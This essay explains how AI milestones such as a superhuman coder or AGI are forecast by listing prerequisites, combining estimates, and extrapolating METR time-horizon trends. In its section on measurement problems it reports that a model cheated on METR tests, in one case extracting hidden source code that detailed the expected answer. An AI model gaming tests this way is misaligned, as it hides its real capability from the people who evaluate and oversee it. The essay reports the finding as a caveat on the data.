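# Forecasting AI milestones from lists of prerequisite capabilities, and where such forecasts go wrong

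## Forecasting a milestone from a list of prerequisites

In AI forecasting, a milestone is a defined future achievement of AI systems whose date or probability someone wants to estimate. Milestones range from passing a particular exam to doing nearly all paid work. A forecaster can judge a milestone as a whole, by weighing the evidence and naming a year. Another method, called decomposition, is to list the milestone's prerequisites, estimate each one, and combine the estimates using a rule. Prerequisites are capabilities or conditions without which AI systems cannot reach the milestone.

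Forecasters have identified prerequisites for the superhuman coder, an AI system that can do all the programming at an AI company. Under the strict definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would on average finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The system must therefore complete projects that take a person weeks, find its way around very large codebases, and work without ready-made tests that show whether the code is right, all quickly and cheaply. Good judgment about which experiments to run is not a prerequisite, because the definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them. Lifland and Jurkovic nevertheless expect the first superhuman coder to have such judgment.

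The list of prerequisites depends on how the milestone is defined. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group that includes Lifland, now uses a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. This milestone, the Automated Coder, replaces a company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to work at the thirtyfold speed required of the superhuman coder. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such differences in definition matter most to people who expect the milestone soon. The blog Planned Obsolescence estimates that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, the time until the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

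AI Futures gives several reasons for breaking a forecast into parts. A forecaster has too many considerations to weigh mentally, and an explicit model lets other people inspect and change each one. Building the model also shows which arguments affect the answer. Within weeks of publication, Lifland changed the superhuman coder model after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson, who would have had nothing to correct if the forecast had been only a date. The median of the model's more detailed version moved from December 2028 to March 2030. A list can also help people who disagree. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* proposes splitting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can) into research problems, such as continual learning and hierarchical planning, and asking people to forecast each one separately.

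Breaking a forecast into prerequisites still leaves guesswork, though. AI Futures acknowledges that data support only some of the values in its model and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecaster has to judge the parts instead of the total, and also whether the list of prerequisites is right.

### Three ways to combine the parts

A forecaster who wants the probability of a milestone by a given date can multiply. If the milestone needs A, B and C, then

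P(milestone) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each factor after P(A) is a conditional probability, the chance of an item given that the earlier items have come true. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used this form for a demanding milestone, AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated probabilities for ten events, including 60% for the invention of the necessary algorithms, 16% for running costs below $25 an hour, 60% for cheap and capable robots, and 70% for avoiding derailment by war. The ten numbers multiply to 0.4%. Robots are on the list because the milestone is defined to include physical work.

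Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low result. Even ten events at 90% each give only 35%. The calculation is sound if all ten events are necessary and each estimate is conditional on the earlier events. Both conditions are hard to meet, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that forecasters may overlook other paths to the milestone or supply unconditional probabilities where the formula needs conditional ones.

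If AI systems must pass through stages in order, with each stage starting only after the previous one ends, the time to the milestone is the sum of the times between stages. Lifland and Jurkovic built their more detailed forecast this way, starting from the point where AI systems reach top scores on a set of AI research tasks. They defined each later stage as everything in the previous stage plus one more difficulty, which guarantees the order. Lifland's median estimates, at the 2024 pace of AI progress, were 3 months for the step to complex codebases, 6 months for the step to working without outside feedback, and 1.4 months for the step to handling several connected projects. The ranges around these medians are wide, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months for the 6-month step, for example. The model therefore draws a value from each range, adds the values, and repeats this many times to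 produce a spread of dates.

Capabilities often develop side by side, and in that case the milestone arrives together with its slowest part:

arrival date = the latest of the arrival dates of all the parts.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) comes close to this form. It starts from the ten cognitive abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote and which scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to a well-educated adult. Khoja and Hiscott describe the whole system as arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". The weakest link in 2025 was continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, on which both models scored zero. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close the other gaps but thought continual learning would require a breakthrough. If they are right, AGI under this definition will arrive at roughly the same time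 as that breakthrough.

Their milestone is a score above 95% on an equally weighted average of ten abilities. This threshold is so high that strength in one ability can do little to offset weakness in another. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth scores 90%, so every ability must score above 50% for the total to pass 95%. Khoja gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, but he did not calculate these figures from a forecast date for each ability.

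The latest-date form and the product are closely related. All the parts have arrived by the end of 2030 if and only if the slowest has, so a forecaster who wants the probability of the milestone by a given date still ends up multiplying probabilities.

### Four ways to get a wrong answer

A decomposition can go wrong in four ways. Its list may include an item that AI systems don't need to reach the milestone, or leave out one that they do. Even if the list is right, the forecaster may estimate an item badly or combine the estimates badly.

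An omission, meaning a real prerequisite missing from the list, makes a product of probabilities too high and a sum of times too short. A forecast that uses the latest date among the prerequisites is too early only if the missing one arrives after all the listed ones. One critic in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion of the scenario that Lifland's forecast accompanied, considers omissions normal because people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, and so discover more gaps once AI systems have crossed the original ones. A respondent on the same page partly agrees, recalling that people once believed chess required general intelligence, but holds that earlier tests were more obviously far from the goal. Neither gives a count of cases.

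Forecasters can also deliberately leave a risk off the list and assume that it won't occur. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that no pandemic, nuclear war or government slowdown would interrupt progress, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemics and economic depression as five separate items. Without those five, their answer would be 1.1% instead of 0.4%. A reader who compares two forecasts has to check the stated assumptions as well as the lists.

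A list can also include a prerequisite that the milestone turns out not to need. The extra item makes a product of probabilities too low and a sum of durations too long, and it delays the latest date if it is the slowest item. Anthony Aguirre's table of missing capabilities in *At the threshold*, from Keep the Future Human, shows how much one such item could matter. Aguirre estimates how likely AI is to match each of fifteen human capabilities by scaling up current techniques, by adding other known techniques, or only with new ones. He gives an 85% chance that sentience needs new techniques, and at most 30% for every other capability. On these estimates, if all fifteen were required, known techniques would have at most a 15% chance of being enough. Without sentience, that ceiling rises to 70%. Aguirre does not treat sentience as a prerequisite, since he notes that AI systems could advance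 AI development without it.

Unnecessary prerequisites can be harder to spot than sentience. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns probabilities to the premises of an argument about catastrophe. It warns that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the overall probability. Ten unnecessary prerequisites at 95% each would cut a forecast by about 40%. The paper treats its own result as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false.

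Estimation error is a wrong probability, date or duration for an item that belongs on the list. It can push the forecast either way. For the step to working without outside feedback, Jurkovic's median was 3 months and Lifland's was 6, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18.3. The highest estimate was about six times the lowest, even though all of them used the same definition of the step. The effect of an error depends on whether the forecast multiplies its estimates or adds them. Halving one factor in a product halves the result, but doubling a step of 1.4 months adds only 1.4 months to a sum.

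Finally, a forecaster with a sound list and sound estimates can still make a combination error by putting the estimates together incorrectly, which can make the forecast too late or too early. Adding the durations of steps that run in parallel gives a date that is too late. Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives too low a result when the items tend to succeed together, as AI capabilities often do. With parallel parts, the usual mistake makes the forecast too early. If three independent parts each have a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, the probability that all three arrive by then is 12.5%, but a forecaster may mistakenly give the whole a 50% chance as well. Project managers call this effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the latest of the merging paths determines when the next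 stage can begin. GAO's *Path Convergence* adds that the chance of starting that stage on time quickly shrinks towards zero as more activities have to finish first.

### One wrong number, two explanations

Suppose a forecaster lists three prerequisites for a coding milestone and gives each a probability of arriving by a certain date, conditional on the ones before it. The numbers are invented: 0.8 for completing long projects, 0.7 for handling large codebases and 0.9 for running cheaply enough. The forecast is

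0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504.

Now suppose the forecaster overlooked a fourth prerequisite, coordination among many AI agents, with a probability of 0.6. The right answer was

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.302.

Suppose instead that the list was complete, but that the forecaster thought too well of AI systems' prospects with large codebases, and that 0.42 would have been the right estimate. The right answer was then

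0.8 × 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.302.

The two results agree exactly, because 0.42 is 0.7 × 0.6. In a product, leaving out an item has the same effect as overrating a listed item by the same factor. Sums behave similarly. If a forecast is five months too short, the forecaster may have left out a five-month step or underestimated a listed step by five months. Someone who knows only that the forecast was 0.504 and should have been 0.302 has to examine the items on the list to tell which error occurred.

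Forecasters who suspect an omission can allow for it without knowing what it is by adding a remainder, often a line called "other". Lifland and Jurkovic include one in their sum for "unknown unknowns". Lifland gave it 5.5 months, Jurkovic 3 and FutureSearch 14.7. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters name communication between agents as their leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty. A remainder can also be an adjustment at the end. In a 2026 update from AI Futures, one forecaster lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to account for unknown unknowns. In the invented example, a line reading "other: 0.6" would have produced the right total in both cases, including the one where nothing was missing.

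A single outcome is not enough to show that a forecast was wrong, let alone why. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The forecast of 0.504 scores 0.246 if the milestone arrives in time and 0.254 if it does not, whatever was wrong with the forecast. If the milestone arrives in time, the correct forecast of 0.302 scores worse, at 0.487.

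If omitted prerequisites cause most of the error in forecasts of AI milestones, forecasters should spend their time searching for missing ones and setting a sensible remainder for any they still miss. A longer list will help little if most of the error comes from poor estimates, and forecasters should then gather better evidence on the items already listed. Which of the two causes more of the error, and does the answer depend on whether a language model or an expert draws up the list?

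## How experts draw up the list

A forecaster working alone can list only the prerequisites that come to mind. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) proposes collecting items from experts in several fields and then mapping how the items depend on one another, in order to find early warning signs of major advances in AI. The paper calls these signs canaries, after the birds that miners once used to detect bad air. A forecaster can use the same method to list prerequisites.

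### Interviews and a causal graph

The method begins with interviews. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about the human capacities that machines lack. They advise against asking experts directly what a distant milestone requires, because experts aren't trained to answer that question. Each limitation the experts name goes on the list as a capability that AI systems still lack. A survey of a much larger group can show which items other experts accept.

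Next, the experts draw a causal graph. Each capability is a point on the graph, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A helps bring about progress on B. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) suggest a later version of the method in which each expert draws a graph alone before the group discusses and merges the graphs, or the whole group draws one together and votes on whatever it cannot settle. The experts can also make the arrows more precise, for example by marking where B is impossible without A.

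The experts then pick out the capabilities with the most outgoing arrows, because progress on these should make progress on many others more likely. A capability also qualifies as a canary if it is a bottleneck, meaning that an important later capability can't be reached without it.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried part of the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts: nine in machine learning, five computer scientists specialising in AI, three philosophers, two mathematicians, two cognitive psychologists, and one each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. Early in the interviews, they asked what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could never do.

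The answers produced a list of 34 capabilities. Some involve language and reasoning, such as grammar, reading comprehension, analogical reasoning and mathematical reasoning. Others are kinds of learning, such as continual learning and learning from small amounts of data. The list also includes common sense, object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) and conscious perception. One item, interpretability, is an ability of people rather than AI systems, since researchers would have to understand what happens inside a network well enough to manipulate it.

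Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves instead of convening experts, so they call the result preliminary. In one chain of arrows, handling abstract concepts helps a system account for things it cannot observe, which helps it reason about causes. The two capabilities with the most outgoing arrows were symbol-like representations (the ability to break inputs into separate, reusable parts) and flexible memory (the ability to store knowledge and later retrieve and update it). The 2021 version, which uses the same interviews, has a third canary, the ability to recognise things that are not visible in a scene, such as another agent's intentions. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that someone has to decide how many arrows a capability needs to count as a canary.

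The graph gives a forecaster less than the formulas in the previous section need. An arrow from A to B means only that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, so B may still arrive without A. The interview questions also concern what deep learning lacks rather than what the milestone requires. An interviewee may doubt that neural networks will ever have conscious perception, but economically useful AI may not need it. The list can therefore include unnecessary prerequisites when the interviewer turns limitations into milestones, and it can omit a real one if everyone expects deep learning to deal with it soon.

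Cremer and Whittlestone admit other limits. Machine learning researchers may exaggerate the importance of their own areas, while experts from other fields may not know what current systems can do. A larger and more varied group should find more of the relevant capabilities but will struggle to agree on one graph. Several of the 34 items may describe the same problem in different words. In the 2021 version, they add that poorly understood milestones will probably turn out to consist of several smaller ones. They also say there that the only way to learn the method's accuracy is to use it and track its predictions.

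### What became of the 34 capabilities

AI systems have since acquired at least five of the capabilities that the experts named. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 has full marks for reading and writing, which covers grammar and reading comprehension. It also has full marks for mathematics, but those tests stop at calculus, and the item on the 2020 list was finding proofs. Field, Douglas and Krueger report better evidence for proofs in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026): an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4 already had full marks on common-sense questions, such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. Chatbots now also answer open-ended questions about pictures, although GPT-5 received only four of the ten points for visual processing as a whole.

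Continual learning was still missing in 2025. Many of the remaining items are hard to check because the 2020 list includes no tests. For example, nobody can tell from a system's answers whether it has "disentangled" representations.

The first canary was symbol-like representations, which Cremer and Whittlestone thought underpin both grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI systems now have both of these abilities. Neural networks may have developed such representations along the way, or grammar and mathematics may never have needed them. In the second case, anyone who waited for the canary before forecasting the other two would have been too late. Without an agreed test for the representations, we can't tell which explanation is right.

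### A list from the theory of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* takes its items from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning with unfamiliar problems, and divides these into narrow ones, such as induction. The AI version has ten domains, worth ten points each.

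| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a clear advantage of taking the list from an existing theory. The theory fixed the domains in advance, so nobody can drop one after seeing a system fail at it without declaring the change. But the tests and weights were chosen later, with AI in mind.

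Researchers also have to choose which parts of the theory to use. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the theory has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, and the AI version leaves out six physical or sensory abilities. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately omits physical skills because its subject is the mind, not the quality of a machine's sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead uses only five domains from the same theory and gives the sensory and motor domain half of the total score. The other four are quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system with full marks in those four but no ability to act physically would score 50%. Memory, where GPT-5 had its worst result under *A Definition of AGI*, is not one of the five domains and would not affect that score.

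*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that averaging scores across domains lets a very good performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. So if long-term memory is a prerequisite for AGI, a forecaster cannot treat GPT-5's total score as the share of the distance to AGI already covered.

### Events that would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for events instead of abilities. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record in general forecasting. The interviews concerned human extinction caused by AI before 2100, so the study is evidence about how to make a list, not about any capability milestone. Each participant estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would substantially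 change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes given that an earlier event had occurred. These events form a tree that branches according to whether each one happens.

The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise conditions and dates. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something on the scale of freezing assets that affect 1% of its population for over a year, or keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it did not. These estimates give the question's value of information, which measures how much the forecaster expects to change their mind on learning the answer. A question scores low if its event would greatly change the forecast but has almost no chance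 of happening.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

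The comparison shows that asking experts what would change their minds works better than borrowing popular questions. However, popular questions are easy to beat because the platforms do not select them for this purpose. The scores also come from only eight people, who had to judge small probabilities quickly. They measure how much those people expect to change their minds. It will become clearer whether the events actually predict anything when the first questions resolve in 2030.

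An event can be informative without being a prerequisite. AI could cause a catastrophe without first locking 5% of a country's voters out of an election. Forecasters care about such a lockout because it would be evidence that other, less visible things had already happened.

### Milestones on the way to automated AI research

Field and colleagues conducted the interviews most closely related to the coding milestones in the previous section. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited about AI that contributes meaningfully to developing the most advanced AI models. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

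Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI systems first speed up human researchers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally carry out whole research cycles. When asked which milestones would indicate a rapid acceleration, participants mentioned coding ability eight times and demonstrations of autonomous research five times. One professor's milestone was 10,000 lines of code without an error. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested an AI system that trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost entirely on its own, and a PhD student suggested one that invents a new training method and shows that it works on a large model.

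Several participants referred to the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR of how long a task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. One company researcher was waiting for a horizon of 40 hours and expected that to take perhaps five more doublings, assuming one about every four months.

Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce many ideas. A list of prerequisites for fully automated research probably has to include this skill, though a list for the superhuman coder can omit it.

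Some of what the participants named is not a requirement. One researcher's milestone was the point at which people can no longer understand how a model works. The 2020 list includes almost the reverse, that researchers must come to understand networks on the way to high-level machine intelligence. Both experts may be right about what they expect to see, but only the 2020 item could be a prerequisite, because the loss of understanding is a possible side effect of progress.

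### What counts as an item

The four lists contain different kinds of things.

| List | Size | Kind of item | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Whittlestone | 34 capabilities | Mostly human faculties, with some technical advances | Causal reasoning; automatic choice of a network's design |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 10 domains | Human faculties with tests | Long-term memory storage |
| McCaslin and colleagues | 75 questions | Observable events with dates | Developers spend over $5 million trying to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 |
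| Field and colleagues | 9 groups of milestones | Tasks, technical advances and observable events | 10,000 correct lines of code |

Events and tasks are the easiest to check, since people can see whether an event has happened or a system completes a task. Checking for a faculty requires a test, which may miss part of what the expert meant. A listed technical advance may also prove unnecessary if engineers find another way to the same result.

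The lists also differ in how finely they divide abilities. In the human theory, long-term storage and retrieval together make up one of 16 broad abilities. *A Definition of AGI* separates storage from retrieval, then divides storage into three kinds of memory and those three into nine skills, including remembering the gist of a story and applying a user's corrections in later conversations. The 2020 interviews produced four items related to storing new information: flexible memory, continual learning, learning from changing data, and reinterpreting old data in the light of new information.

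Some of this variation comes from the person who compiles the answers, since two compilers with the same transcripts could produce lists of quite different lengths. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each interviewee's own terms, which is partly why their list has near-duplicates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a study of what AI forecasting researchers should work on, collected answers from 15 experts and merged those that meant the same thing.

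How finely a list divides capabilities also changes the numbers. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the items together and is reluctant to put any of them above 90%. Memory storage then contributes a factor of at most 0.9 if it is listed as one item, 0.73 as three items, and 0.39 as nine. The last figure is far too low if the nine skills are likely to arrive together, as they may well be if one breakthrough would supply them all. Averages also depend on how the list is divided. *A Definition of AGI* gives memory three of its ten domains. Merging those three and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65%, with no change in what the system can do.

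How finely a list divides the work affects whether a forecaster's mistake looks like an omission or a poor estimate. For example, a forecaster might forget that an AI system working on a week-long project has to remember on Thursday what it learned on Monday. If the list consists of faculties, memory will be missing from it. If the list has the single item "completes 40-hour projects", nothing will be missing, but the forecaster will give that item too high a probability. A count of omissions in old forecasts therefore means little unless we know how finely the lists divide the work.

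### Do independent lists agree?

If several groups independently drew up lists for the same milestone, the overlap would give some idea of how much each had missed. The four lists here have different targets, so they allow only a rough comparison. The 2020 interviews and *A Definition of AGI* both include mathematics, reading comprehension and memory. The 2020 experts also named the ability to form theories and testable hypotheses, which resembles the research ideas that worried the 2025 participants. Sustained independent work is prominent in the 2025 interviews but not in *A Definition of AGI*. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that this definition excludes autonomous agency. Memory is not among the nine groups of milestones from the 2025 interviews, perhaps because a 40-hour task already requires it.

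People also give different answers to the same question. In the 2025 interviews, even coding came up as a milestone only eight times. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people concerned about AI risk with sceptics, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the questions most informative to each group as "fairly distinct". The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes, meaning sub-questions whose answers could change their conclusion, tended to be about aligning AI systems' goals with human ones, while the sceptics' were more often about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

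*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a way to find out why two forecasters disagree. One of them takes the other's list of prerequisites and fills in their own probabilities. If the result stays close to that forecaster's original answer, the two disagree mainly about the estimates. If it moves most of the way to the other forecaster's answer, most of the disagreement comes from the lists.

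Experts' lists can agree and still be incomplete. Suppose a milestone has ten prerequisites and two experts list six each. If they choose independently and at random, on average their lists will share 3.6 items and together miss 1.6. If the experts have the same training and both think of the same six, their lists will be identical and miss four.

Participants in the 2025 interviews had several reasons to give similar answers. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Their standard questions brought up the AI 2027 scenario before asking about milestones. Participants who named the time horizon were relying on one organisation's measurements, so their judgments were not fully independent. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often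 saw fundamental obstacles. Participants also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did.

Agreement between such groups deserves more weight than agreement within one. Optimists and sceptics both distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, though they disagreed about how soon AI would manage either. But nearly all of them were AI researchers, and neither group would have raised a gap that their whole profession overlooks. Cremer and Whittlestone invited philosophers, psychologists and an expert on animal cognition for this reason, although 14 of their 25 interviewees still came from machine learning and computer science.

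## How each prerequisite is estimated

If researchers have measured a capability repeatedly, a forecaster can extend the trend to the level that the milestone requires. Otherwise the forecaster or surveyed experts have to judge when the capability will arrive. Most estimates combine trends with judgment, because a trend may show when AI systems will reach a given level but not which level the milestone requires. For example, someone has to decide whether a system must complete a week's work or a month's before it can replace a programmer.

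### Extending a measured trend

METR's time horizon is the trend that forecasters of coding milestones use most. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each AI system about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to each system's results:

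P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and that probability is one half when t equals h. Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

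In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated new horizons for 14 models. On the enlarged suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (METR's interval is 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days since 2024 (METR gives no interval). The old suite had given 109 days for the period since 2024, so the result depends partly on which tasks are included.

Suppose that a prerequisite is a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a working month, and that the best system has reached 16 hours. The number of doublings still needed is

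log₂(160 ÷ 16) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32.

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Wait from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025, 170 tasks | 688 days |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, 228 tasks | 435 days |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, 228 tasks | 296 days |

Starting the trend in a different year changes the estimated date by more than a year. The longer series includes more models, but the shorter one is closer to the period the forecaster cares about.

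Later measurements allow a rough check of these trends. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. From that starting point, the 207-day trend predicts a horizon of about 14 hours by September 2026, when Astra was released, and the 89-day trend predicts about 48 hours. A 40-hour week is much closer to the second prediction. The comparison is loose because the Astra figure is second-hand and the November suite contains new tasks, but the 207-day trend, which was published with a confidence interval, did worse. Such an interval covers uncertainty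 about the past rate, but not the chance that the rate will change.

The rate may change again. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is longer than 89 days. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes another METR report, from November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. If that help keeps growing, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time will give dates that are too late. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

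### Problems with the measurements

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite. Only 31 of that suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those 31. The example above therefore starts at the limit of what the suite could reliably measure and ends at ten times that limit.

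The starting point is itself uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a wider range than the tenfold increase in the example. Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting them could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A 30% lower starting point would add about half a doubling to the wait, or 46 days at the fast rate and 107 at the slow one.

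Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's result together. But even the slope depends on treating each doubling as equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measures the pace while systems are moving through the 2-to-30-minute range will expect later doublings too soon.

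Newer models also cheat on tests. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

### Choosing the level that counts

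A forecaster who accepts the trend must still decide how reliable a system has to be to meet the prerequisite. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but double at almost the same rate. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds about 2.3 doublings, or 207 days at the fast rate and 481 at the slow one. Failures also tend to concentrate in particular tasks. METR's page on time horizons reports that among tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A company that wants to replace all its programmers needs a system that can do the tasks GPT-5 always failed.

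Forecasters must also choose whose time to count. Kwa and colleagues found that on real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did. A task that takes a newcomer 160 hours might therefore take an experienced colleague only 9 to 32 hours. If "a month of work" means a month for that colleague, the milestone is several doublings further away.

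Horizons also vary by field of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. Even within AI research, results on real work differ from those on test suites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. These figures imply a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours for OpenAI's own research, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

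Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He notes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Kwa and colleagues earlier found that AI systems did worse on messy tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. OpenAI's figures are also consistent with fairly fast growth. Its agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than at two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the task length they could handle at that success rate at least doubled in seven months. The evidence that the gap is large is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is widening. A constant gap delays the forecast by a fixed number of doublings, but a widening one means that the forecaster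 has used the wrong growth rate.

### Prerequisites without a trend

Some prerequisites have no trend to extrapolate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so their scores show no rate of improvement. Wars, regulation and companies' decisions have no measured level that rises towards a threshold. Several capabilities from the 2020 expert interviews have no agreed test, so nobody has a series of results for them.

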